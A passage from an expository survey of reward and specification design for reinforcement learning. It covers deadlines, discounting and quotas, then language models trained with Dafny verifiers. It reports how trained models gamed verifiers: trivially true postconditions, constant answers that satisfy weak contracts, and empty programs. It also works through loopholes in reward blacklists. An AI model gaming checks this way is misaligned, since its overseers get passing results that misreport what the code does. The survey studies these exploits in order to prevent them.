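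*DLER* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues that the usual loss of accuracy comes from poor optimization, not from simple penalties. Its method cuts off answers at a fixed length and changes how training normalizes and samples rewards. The paper reports reducing output by more than 70 percent while exceeding the accuracy of all earlier baselines. Unlike a per-token penalty, however, a cut-off does not reward a model for shortening an answer that already fits.

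A length penalty can shorten a model's answers without making it give up. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), models trained with such a penalty stopped writing out their reasoning on most school mathematics problems but kept writing it out on difficult ones. Accuracy collapsed only when answers became too short for the model's ability. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested several penalties on three models and found that the best strength varied with both the method and the model. A designer therefore has to search for a suitable value for each combination, as with the pit robot's window.

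Some designers make the exact value less critical. *SearchArt* (2026) uses a reward that rises with the number of turns and then levels off, so a search agent gains nothing from small changes in the number of turns within a reasonable range. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains a model to plan chemical syntheses, allows 20 calls to its prediction model without penalty, then deducts 0.02 for each further call, up to a total of 0.3. A run that never produces a valid tool call scores −1.5, which is worse than the score for a genuine attempt that fails. This penalizes complete inaction, but an agent can avoid the −1.5 by making one valid call and then giving up.

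## How can a specification rule out endless postponement?

A progress obligation such as F delivered makes an idle robot fail, but it sets no limit on how long the robot may take. Suppose a robot gets one attempt at a delivery and can prepare for any number of steps first. After k steps, the attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−k), which is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and about 0.999 after ten. Each extra step brings the probability closer to 1 without reaching it, so there is no optimal time to stop preparing. A robot that keeps preparing whenever another step would improve its chances never attempts the delivery and scores 0.

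This example needs infinitely many states. In a finite MDP, every LTL goal has an optimal policy that needs only finite memory, as Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. But a learner can still postpone forever if acting now and waiting are equally good. If preparation stops helping after ten steps, attempting the delivery then and attempting it one step later both succeed with probability 0.999. A learner that breaks every such tie in favor of waiting never delivers.

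Some reward schemes are designed to give fast and slow policies the same return. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) discuss eventual discounting, which discounts visits to the automaton's accepting states but not the steps between them. For the task F a, every policy that eventually reaches a gets the same return, however long it takes.

The table compares several remedies on the preparation example.

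| Objective | Best preparation time | Score | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed eventually | None is best | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| Succeed within some unnamed bound | None is best | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| Succeed after at most 5 steps | 5 steps | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Discount of 0.9 per step | 3 steps | 0.638 | 0.875 |
| Deadline that expires with probability 0.1 per step | 3 steps | 0.638 | 0.875 |

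With the discount, k steps of preparation are worth 0.9^k × (1 − 2^(−k)). This gives 0.608 for two steps, 0.638 for three and 0.615 for four.

### Deadlines for a response

A designer can add a deadline to the parcel rule:

G(request → F≤k delivered).

Every request must now lead to a delivery at the same step or within the next k steps. Ordinary LTL has no operator for this bound (F≤k), but the designer can express it with k nested "next" operators. These formulas quickly get long, so an automaton with a counter is more convenient in practice.

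If one delivery settles every open request, the automaton only has to track the age of the oldest request, because newer requests have later deadlines and the same delivery settles them. For a deadline of k, it needs one state for "nothing owed", one for each age from 0 to k − 1, and one for "violated". That makes k + 2 states, or 7 for a deadline of 5.

If every customer needs a separate parcel and the deadline is k steps, the automaton must track which of the last k steps brought a request that is still open. With at most one request per step, there are 2^k possible patterns, or 32 for a deadline of 5 and over a million for a deadline of 20.

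Adding a deadline does not prevent the robot from satisfying the specification by keeping the counter shut. Suppose the robot delivers with probability 0.9 overall but meets the deadline with probability 0.7. The deadline lowers the score for opening the counter from 0.92 to 0.76, while keeping it shut still scores 1.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines and gives the agent explicit waiting actions. In its taxi example, the agent gets more reward if it pauses at each step, as a driver might in heavy traffic, but it must pick up its passenger by time 14. Without that limit, the bonus could encourage the taxi to delay the pickup. The learner only needs to distinguish the clock values 0 to 14 and a single value for all later times, because those times all fail the condition.

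Clocks also let a designer penalize delay in particular states. Roy and colleagues compare two runs with the same movements and the same total waiting time, but one step of that waiting happens in a different state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is about 6.4 if the agent spends that step in a state with a low waiting penalty, and about 5.1 if it spends it in a state with a high one.

### A bound that nobody names

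Sometimes a designer wants prompt responses but doesn't know what deadline is reasonable. Prompt-LTL adds a "prompt eventually" operator, which *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) explains as requiring an event within a fixed number of steps, k. A system is prompt if a single k works for all its runs, but the designer doesn't have to choose k. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out that ordinary LTL cannot enforce such a bound.

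Alur and Henzinger's finitary fairness (1994) applies the same idea to assumptions about scheduling. Ordinary fairness means that every process eventually gets its turn. Finitary fairness also requires each wait to stay within some fixed but unknown bound. A system that must respond promptly usually needs such an assumption, because a process cannot guarantee a prompt response if there is no bound on how long it waits for its turn.

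Chance can also make promptness unattainable. If a robot has a 90 percent chance of delivering at each step, it eventually delivers with probability 1, but for any k, some runs take longer than k steps. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) gives a similar example, in which each run has its own bound but no single bound covers them all. If requests keep arriving forever, then for any fixed bound, almost every run of the delivery robot contains a longer delay. The robot then satisfies the ordinary rule G(request → F delivered) with probability 1 and the prompt version with probability 0.

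In the preparation example, promptness is too weak. A robot that prepares for a million steps before delivering is still prompt, because a million is a bound. If training episodes have a fixed length, that length already bounds every delivery, so the prompt operator adds nothing to "eventually". A learner needs either a specific deadline or a rule that makes later success worth less.

### Random deadlines

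*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposes geometric LTL, in which temporal operators have a fixed probability of expiring at each step. "Eventually deliver" fails if it expires before the delivery, while "always stay quiet" succeeds if it expires before the robot makes a noise.

If the deadline has a 0.1 probability of expiring at each step, it lasts ten steps on average. The probability that it is still in force after k steps is 0.9^k, so in the preparation example it has the same effect as a discount of 0.9. Unlike a fixed deadline, it needs no clock, because the chance of expiry never changes.

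Littman and colleagues tested this on grids of 25 squares. The agent had to reach a red square without touching a blue one, then go to a green square. Combining the grid with the specification produced an MDP with only 98 states. On a grid where blue squares formed a partial wall, the agent's optimal policy was to go around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ended once it reached red.

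Random expiry also weakens safety requirements. Suppose a robot has a 0.1 percent chance of a collision at every step. Over an infinite run, it satisfies "never collide" with probability 0. If the requirement has a 10 percent chance of expiring at every step, that probability rises to about 0.99. The designer may therefore want different expiry rates for the goal and the safety requirement.

### Discounted operators

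Discounted LTL gives each trace a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. In the version that Alur and colleagues study, F_λ p scores λ^n if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does. G_λ p scores 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. A conjunction's score is the lower of its two parts' scores.

These scores reward early success, but a conjunction can bring postponement back. Suppose a robot can't deliver without making a noise, and its specification is

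F_λ delivered ∧ G_λ quiet.

A delivery at step n is worth the smaller of λ^n and 1 − λ^n. Delivering at step 0 breaks the silence immediately and scores 0, so the robot waits. With λ = 0.9, the best policy delivers at step 7 and scores 0.478. With λ = 0.99, it delivers at step 69 and scores almost exactly 0.5. Without discounting, no policy could satisfy the specification, so every policy would score 0, which would alert the designer to the conflict.

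Alur and colleagues show that if all operators share one discount factor, a reward machine can compute the score and a finite-memory policy is optimal. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

Discounting can also make an agent choose speed over reliability, as in the earlier example of a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of a trap. Jackermeier and Abate discount every time step because they want efficient policies, and they accept that this may slightly lower the probability of satisfying the specification. The size of the drop depends on the discount factor.

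### Which goals can an agent learn with a guarantee?

Deadlines also affect which guarantees a learner can meet after limited experience. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a PAC learner must find a policy within ε of the best score with probability at least 1 − δ. The experience it needs may grow with the number of states and actions and with the required precision, but it must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

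In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first H steps of any trace, for some fixed H, are enough to decide whether the trace satisfies it. (In finitary fairness, by contrast, the bound is unknown.) The formula F goal, "eventually reach the goal", isn't finitary, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal after H steps might still reach it later.

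The proof uses two nearly identical worlds, each with a starting state and two actions. In one world, action A leads to the goal with probability p at each step, and action B leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the other world, the actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while an agent that always takes the wrong one never does. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart until it has left the starting state at least once.

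Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.1, the minimum is 16 samples when p = 0.1 and 1,609 when p = 0.001. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

They also ran several existing algorithms on these worlds with tolerance 0.1, values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and up to 100,000 samples. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed for a 90 percent chance of finding a near-optimal policy.

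A deadline of 20 steps makes the goal learnable, partly because a wrong choice then lowers the score by less. If the right action has a probability p = 0.001 of reaching the goal at each step, it reaches the goal in time with a probability of only about 0.02. The wrong action scores 0, which is within the allowed 0.1 of the best score. The learner can therefore meet the guarantee without finding out which action leads to the goal.

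A guarantee requires both a deadline on each response and a limit on how long the rule applies. F≤k delivered is finitary, but G(request → F≤k delivered) is a safety requirement, so a robot that has met every deadline so far could still miss one later. If the rule covers only requests in the first H steps, H + k steps are enough to decide whether a trace satisfies it. Fixed-length training episodes provide this limit automatically.

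Other methods can also recover a guarantee. Alur and colleagues give a PAC learning algorithm for discounted LTL, and Yang and colleagues cite algorithms that work if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in the environment. Many practical systems instead use a reward with adjustable parameters, such as a discount factor. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these rewards as proxies whose optimal policies become optimal for the LTL goal only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

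### Counting deliveries

The specification G F delivered requires a robot to keep delivering forever, but it allows the gaps between deliveries to grow without limit. For example, a robot can satisfy it by delivering at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling the gap each time. It then makes 11 deliveries in its first 1,024 steps and only 9 more in the next million.

A specification can rule out endless postponement by requiring at least m deliveries in every k consecutive steps. If it requires 3 deliveries in every 20 steps, a delivery robot can never go more than 17 steps without one. To check this, an automaton must track when the last few deliveries happened. Requiring 3 deliveries in each separate block of 20 steps is simpler to check, since the automaton needs only a counter and a clock. But the robot could then make three deliveries at the start of one block and three at the end of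 the next, leaving a gap of 34 steps.

Some tasks depend on a count that the designer can't fix beforehand, such as delivering one parcel for every request. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines to handle these tasks. The automaton can increase or decrease a counter and check whether it is zero. For the parcel robot, each request would add 1 and each delivery would subtract 1, so one delivery could no longer satisfy ten requests.

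In one task, the agent collects a random number of mail items, makes one coffee for each recipient, and delivers everything. An automaton with two counters needs three working states for this, however much mail there is. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of subtask and counter value. In another task, the agent had to observe one symbol N times and later a different one N times. Over 40 trials for each method, a single counting automaton handled every N, while the alternatives had to learn a separate policy for each value.

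The learner still has to take the counter's value into account. To learn from less experience, Bester and colleagues update the learner's estimates after each real step for the counter's actual value and for every other value it could have held. Counters are convenient but not necessary for a fixed quota, because an ordinary reward machine with m + 1 states can count to m.

Repeated tasks can also be hard to learn from a pass-or-fail reward. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent had to satisfy a condition a set number of times. One learner maximized the probability of satisfying the formula for this task, and another maximized robustness, a score that gives partial credit to traces that come close. After training, the first learner's policy satisfied the formula with probability 0 and the second learner's with probability 1.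 With unlimited training, the first would have done at least as well, but without partial credit it effectively searched at random.

Like a witness floor, a quota encourages the robot to pick easy work. Suppose the robot needs three deliveries and has time for only three attempts. At the earlier delivery rates of 0.99 for light parcels and 0.7 for heavy ones, it meets the quota with probability 0.97 if all three parcels are light and 0.69 if one is heavy. The robot therefore serves customers with light parcels and stops after the third delivery. If there are too few customers, it may create requests itself, as it did when the specification required a request.

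### Last-minute and rushed actions

A fixed deadline does not reward finishing early, so the robot in the preparation example uses all five steps. If a slow door then delays it by one step after deployment, its score falls from 0.969 to 0. A robot that prepared for four steps would have met the deadline despite the delay and scored 0.938. A random deadline discourages waiting until the last step because every extra step of preparation carries some risk of missing the deadline.

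*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studies how agents behave when an episode has a fixed end. In its simplest example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump, it loses 1 at every remaining step, so the best policy is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn to do this, and the best it can do is never jump.

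In experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that could see how much time remained learned to throw itself forward just before the end of the episode. This gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued. Without that information and without discounting, the agent sometimes stayed in place and collected the bonus for remaining upright. Showing the agent the remaining time can therefore prevent idling, but it also lets the agent exploit the end of the episode.

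A deadline can also make an agent take more risks as time runs out. In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars, an agent driving a car must reach an exit nine places ahead. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

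Suppose the car is one place from the exit and stays there if it neither advances nor crashes. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying in the queue with probability 0.5, so the driver overtakes. With two steps left, the driver does better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car hasn't moved, which succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.88 for overtaking immediately and again if necessary. To stop the driver from overtaking at the last step, the designer would need a crash penalty more than three times the reward for arriving.

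### Deadlines that the agent cannot meet

If no policy can meet a deadline, all policies score 0 and the agent gains nothing by trying. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent has three steps to reach a goal on a grid and loses 1 point per move. If it is given a clock, it learns to stay put when both goals are too far away. This is the right choice under that objective, but a designer who prefers a late delivery to none has to reward late deliveries as well. Bounded response has the same problem, because one missed deadline violates G(request → F≤k delivered) for the whole episode, so the robot gains nothing by serving later customers.

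A designer can check whether a deadline is realistic by calculating a lower bound on the chance of meeting it. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) assumes that each step towards the goal succeeds with at least some known probability and that a failed step sets the agent back by at most a known distance. Suppose the goal is three steps away, each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failure moves the agent one step back. The lower bound is then about 0.73 for a deadline of three steps and 0.93 for a deadline of five.

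The same calculation can stop an agent from leaving too late. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes a bound on the probability of success for every state and remaining time, and restricts the agent's actions during training to keep that probability above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent in this example would have to set out when five steps remain. The method requires some knowledge of which transitions are likely, but not a full model of the environment.

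### Deadlines longer than the episode

Suppose the robot has 300 steps to deliver each parcel, but training episodes last only 200. If a request still open at the end of the episode counts as a failure, the robot must deliver every parcel by then, and must deliver immediately if the request comes at the last step. If the automaton instead rejects a trace only after a deadline has passed, no episode can violate the rule, and the robot can ignore every request. Even if the deadline were 20 steps, the robot could still ignore all requests in the last 20 steps under this second rule.

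Pardo and colleagues offer a remedy for tasks that continue beyond the training episode. When time runs out, the learner treats the episode as interrupted and adds its estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With this method, a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In another experiment, an agent trained with this method on 50-step episodes learned to push a cube to a series of targets. In 1,000-step tests, it reached far more targets than an agent trained in the standard way.

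The method depends on accurate estimates of what happens after the interruption, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states. For the 300-step delivery rule, some episodes would have to start with a request that is already more than 100 steps old. Otherwise, no deadline would pass during an episode, and the learner could not learn the consequences of missing one.

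## Do these remedies work for language models trained against program verifiers?

Language models can also satisfy a specification trivially when the specification describes a program. A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Researchers train models with verifiers by having the model write a program, its specification or both, and rewarding it if the proof succeeds. This training needs no human graders, and a proof covers inputs that tests would miss. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification, and almost any program meets a specification that requires almost nothing.

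Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, is convenient for this kind of training because it has a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions, marked "requires", which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, marked "ensures", which the outputs must meet. Programmers also write loop invariants, facts that hold on every pass through a loop, because the verifier often needs them to complete a proof.

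### Two specifications that verify for free

This method returns the larger of two integers:

```
method Max(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= x && m >= y
  ensures m == x || m == y
{
  if x >= y { m := x; } else { m := y; }
}
```

Together, the two postconditions allow exactly one output for each pair of inputs. For 3 and 5, the output must be 5. If a model replaced both postconditions with "ensures true", the verifier would accept the method whatever integer it returned, as long as it could not crash or run forever.

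Adding "requires false" is an even easier way to pass. A postcondition applies only to inputs that meet the precondition, and no input meets this one, so the pass is vacuous as well as trivial. The method now verifies even with the postcondition m == x + 1000, and even if its body could crash. But a caller must prove the precondition before using the method, and no caller can prove "false", so the method is useless to other code.

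A model can write a weak specification itself, or it can receive one and write a program that exploits it. The two cases need different remedies, because a model that writes the specification controls what the verifier checks.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write the missing specifications for finished Dafny programs. They first trained each model to imitate 3,000 examples annotated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used reinforcement learning on 4,500 more programs.

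Their first reward function gave credit for output that compiled and verified. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and add ones that are always true. One specification for a game board included the postconditions 500 <= 5000 and "abc" == "abc". Another added "or true" to a condition on the output.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference that Claude had written. The verifier checks two implications:

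1. Every input that meets the reference precondition also meets the new one.
2. On those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

For the Max method above, "requires false" fails the first check and "ensures true" fails the second. The impossible postcondition "ensures false" would pass both, since "false" implies everything, but the verifier would then reject the method. The strength check therefore works only alongside ordinary verification.

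The table gives the results on 512 held-out programs for the smallest and largest models. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Model and training | Verifies | At least as strong as the reference | Strong share of verified output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 54% |
| 0.5B, verifier reward | 92.8% | 20.7% | 22% |
| 0.5B, strength reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% | 46% |
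| 14B, imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B, verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| 14B, strength reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

Under the verifier reward, the small model's verification rate almost tripled, while its rate of strong specifications rose by less than three points. Anyone who tracked only the verification rate would have chosen the wrong reward for both model sizes. The strength reward produced less verified output but many more specifications of the quality the designers wanted. On 300 harder programs assembled from several functions, the 14B model's rate of strong specifications rose from 4.7 percent after imitation alone to 7.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

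One program searches a square grid for a princess. The model trained on the verifier reward wrote a specification that guaranteed only that each coordinate of the answer lies between −1 and the edge of the grid, so almost any wrong position would pass. With the strength reward, the model's specification guaranteed that the returned square contains the princess or, if the answer is (−1, −1), that the grid has no princess. This improved on the reference specification, which covered only grids that contain a princess.

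Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of a 3B model trained with the strength reward. They classified 60 specifications as too weak, 51 as impossible for the verifier to prove, and only 4 as trivial. Some of the weak cases had technical causes, such as a comparison that Dafny could not parse. There is no matching count for the model trained on the verifier reward alone, so we cannot tell how much the strength reward reduced trivial specifications.

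Some doubtful specifications can be mistaken for successes. In a small demonstration, the trained model annotated a method that divides 100 by x. It correctly required x to be nonzero, but also required x to divide 100 exactly, which the method does not need. The contract therefore doesn't cover inputs such as 3, so a method that returned nonsense for 3 would still satisfy it. Yan and colleagues present this as the model making a hidden assumption explicit, but their first check would reject the extra precondition if the reference required only a nonzero x.

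If the reference is weak, the check still gives full credit to any specification that matches it, and the model earns no additional reward for writing a stronger one.

### Testing a specification against wrong outputs

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the reference with tests. They illustrate the method with a program that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty:

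1. A language model proposes inputs, such as [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and the empty array.
2. The program runs on them and returns 5 and −1.
3. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs: 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 for the first array, and 99 for the empty one.
4. The score is the share of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

Suppose a specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the output to be at least as large as every element. It rejects an output of 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for the empty array, because its "if" condition is false in that case. The empty-array test therefore penalizes a model for narrowing the precondition, which is how a model avoids the trigger in this setting. A test suite without an empty array would not detect the narrowing.

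The full reward adds 0.05 for output that contains code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 in proportion to how many wrong outputs the specification rejects. Only specifications that verify can earn the last part. Huang and colleagues also set the total reward to zero for vacuous annotations such as "ensures true" or "requires false", for changing the program, and for inserting unproved assumptions.

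Without the rule that gives it zero reward, "ensures true" could earn 0.50 by verifying, while a serious specification that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. The model might then converge on vacuous annotations before it learned to write good ones. Huang and colleagues never trained a model without this rule, so its effect is unknown.

A blacklist is also easy to get around. The table below applies the weights from Huang and colleagues to five specifications of the array program, assuming each verifies. The extra 0.50 in the fourth column depends on matching a reference, assumed here to be the weak specification in the third row.

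| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected | Blacklist only | Blacklist and reference | Blacklist and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ensures true" | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output is at least −1 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Non-empty arrays only: output at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| Output at least as large as every element, and an element if the array is non-empty | 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
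| The same, and −1 for the empty array | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Output is at least −1" is true but almost useless, and no short list of banned phrases would include it. It earns 0.50 under all three schemes.

Whether a serious specification earns more reward than a near-trivial one depends on the model's skill. Suppose a serious attempt always compiles, verifies with probability p and, if it verifies, rejects a fraction s of the wrong outputs. Its expected reward is 0.20 + p(0.30 + 0.50s). Even a perfect specification, with s = 1, beats the near-trivial one only if p is above 0.375. At s = 0.5, p has to exceed about 0.55. Only 33.6 percent of the output from the 0.5B model in the earlier table verified after imitation. If its serious attempts verified at that rate, a nearly empty specification would earn more reward on average.

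Giving the 0.30 reward only to specifications that reject at least one wrong output would close this loophole, but the model would then have an incentive to find the easiest clause that rejects one.

### What the tests achieved

Huang and colleagues started from the imitation-trained models that Yan and colleagues had released, and compared the test-based reward with a version of the reference-based one. They trained on about 4,400 programs with roughly 12 wrong outputs each. The main evaluation used 232 longer programs that played no part in training. These are the results for the 7B models, with eight attempts per program:

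| Training | Verifies | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Reference-based reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Test-based reward | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

The last column is the most persuasive because the test-based reward gave better results there without ever using the reference. However, the absolute numbers are low. Even with eight attempts, the best model produced a verified specification for only about one program in six.

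The middle column must include specifications that the verifier rejected, because it could not exceed the first column if it counted only verified ones. A specification that forbids every output would score 100 percent on this measure.

The researchers retrained a 1.5B model with one part of the reward removed at a time. Without the reward for verification, the model rejected 29.4 percent of wrong outputs, compared with 22.2 percent under the full reward, but its output passed verification less often than that of the model trained only by imitation, because it had learned to write specifications too strict for the program to meet. Without the tests, it rejected 19.1 percent, only slightly more than the 17.8 percent from imitation alone. If the blacklist stayed in place during that run, which is unclear from the description, then banning trivial forms and rewarding verification achieved little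 by themselves.

Weak specifications also cause verification failures elsewhere in a program. Dafny checks a method's callers using only the method's specification, not its body. If the array program's specification allows it to return numbers that are not in the array, Dafny cannot verify a caller that relies on getting an element of the array. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the test-based reward also raised the verification rate.

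The two kinds of grading led to different specifications for findItem, a method that reports whether a list contains a given name. The reference specification requires only that any match the method reports exists, so a method that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. The reference rejects just 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained on the reference-based reward added a condition about the first item in the list, and its specification rejected 5 of 8. That specification already earned full credit, so training offered no further reward for covering later items. The model trained on tests wrote a specification that covered every item and rejected all 8.

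Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can reject all of the dozen or so wrong outputs in a test suite and still be inaccurate. They did not measure how many specifications with full scores accept wrong outputs that were not tested. The tests also require specifications that a computer can execute, which excluded 17 percent of the otherwise suitable training programs. Building the suites for about 5,000 programs cost only around $250, but scoring the output took nearly half the time of each training step.

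This reward also cannot distinguish buggy behavior from intended behavior, because it treats any output the program does not produce as wrong. One of the buggy programs from Yan and colleagues should compute the absolute value of x but returns x unchanged. Their model wrote the intended contract, that the output is never negative, and Dafny exposed the bug when it failed to verify the method. The test-based reward would give that contract 0.20 and the contract "output equals x" 1.00, because the second contract describes the faulty program exactly.

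### When the weak specification comes with the task

In the opposite arrangement, the task supplies the specification and the model writes the program. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model this way on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used commands that switch off verification, also earned 0.

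The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which the thesis reports as 2.2 and 58.1 percent. Programs that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1 each, so these percentages are not pass rates. A reward of 0.581 implies that between 53 and 58 percent of the programs verified.

Tan then read the output that the training software had logged at each checkpoint for the five held-out problems. The programs had become short and repetitive. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be nonnegative, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a helper function that computes the area, and the model called the helper.

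Tan calls both behaviors specification hacking. Returning 0 gives a wrong program that meets a weak contract, whereas calling the helper gives the right answer, and the only loss is that the model did not practice deriving it. A team that wanted working software might accept the second program, but one that wanted to teach the model algorithms would reject both.

The safeguards against cheating could not catch either case, because the model had not altered the specification. The thesis defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden command, so neither program counts toward it. The diagnosis is based on five problems, so nobody knows how much of the rise to 0.581 came from hacking.

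### Filtering the tasks

Tan next removed bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks on how faithfully the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Tan deliberately allowed a little leakage, and the filter kept 1,149 tasks. It kept only 196 of the 677 tasks from the collection used in the first experiment.

On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 is not a reliable measure of the earlier hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks, the new set drew on other sources, and the model had to answer in a different format. Tan did not count exploits on the filtered tasks, so it is unclear how many remained. A weak specification that Claude had rated as faithful would still accept a constant answer.

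Filtering has a further cost. Since training compares attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing when all of them earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99 percent at p = 0.5 but only 8 percent at p = 0.01. The exploitable tasks had supplied many of the early successes, and without them the model rarely had anything to learn from.

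To provide more guidance, Tan gave a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, up to four attempts per task and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 percent before training to 31.1 percent at the end. This rise is a better measure of the effect of training than the thesis's comparison of 31.1 percent with the smaller model's 9.7 percent, because the 9.7 percent is an average reward for a single attempt.

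Almost none of the gain came from repairing mistakes. Of 90 logged held-out successes, 87 came on the first attempt. In the training logs, 558 runs began with a failure, and only 14 of them recovered. In 293 of the 558, the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty program. An empty program that compiled earned 0.1, the same as a serious program whose proof failed, so the model earned nothing extra for continuing to work on a proof that would fail. Tan did not test whether this partial credit caused the collapse.

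### Finding weak tasks before training

A designer who supplies the specifications can look for these exploits without training a model, much as a do-nothing script reveals that a shut counter scores 1. One script could submit a program that returns 0 or an empty list for every task. Any task it passes, like the cowbell problem, has a specification that accepts a constant. A second script could submit a program that returns the value of the helper function in the postcondition, which would flag the farm problem. Both scripts need only the verifier and don't require another model to evaluate the task.

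Where a trusted solution exists, the designer could also reuse the wrong outputs from Huang and colleagues and measure what share the supplied specification rejects. The reference specification for findItem, which rejects only 2 of 8, would stand out. Unlike a constant-answer script, this test would catch specifications that are weak in only some cases, and the designer could then strengthen the contract instead of discarding the task. Keeping tasks matters because so few verified programs exist to train on, although no experiment has yet compared repairing such tasks with removing them.

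## Does a patch remove the exploit or move it?

A patch can remove one trivial behaviour but make another optimal, and if every patch did this, a designer would never finish patching. For example, when the designer required a request, the parcel robot made the request itself. When the designer raised the step penalty too far, the pit robot jumped into the nearest pit.

### Four patches for one parcel counter

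Training favours the highest-scoring behaviour that the objective still allows. It therefore favours the intended behaviour only after the designer has excluded every unintended behaviour that scores higher.

Suppose the parcel robot can open its counter for at most one hour per episode. A customer makes a request with probability 0.8 at the busy hour and 0.1 at the quiet hour. As before, half the episodes involve light parcels (delivery probability 0.99) and half heavy ones (0.7), and the robot observes which kind it has before opening the counter. The second column of the table shows the scores under the original rule, G(request → F delivered).

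| Behaviour | Score | Customers served per episode | Score if requests come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Quiet hour, light parcels only | 0.9995 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Busy hour, light parcels only | 0.996 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Quiet hour, all parcels | 0.9845 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Busy hour, all parcels (intended) | 0.876 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

If the designer bans a counter that never opens, the robot moves to the second row and serves about one customer in 20 episodes. Banning that behaviour too raises the number to about eight. A third ban lowers it to fewer than two, because the next behaviour in the ranking happens to be less useful. The robot provides the intended service only after the fourth ban.

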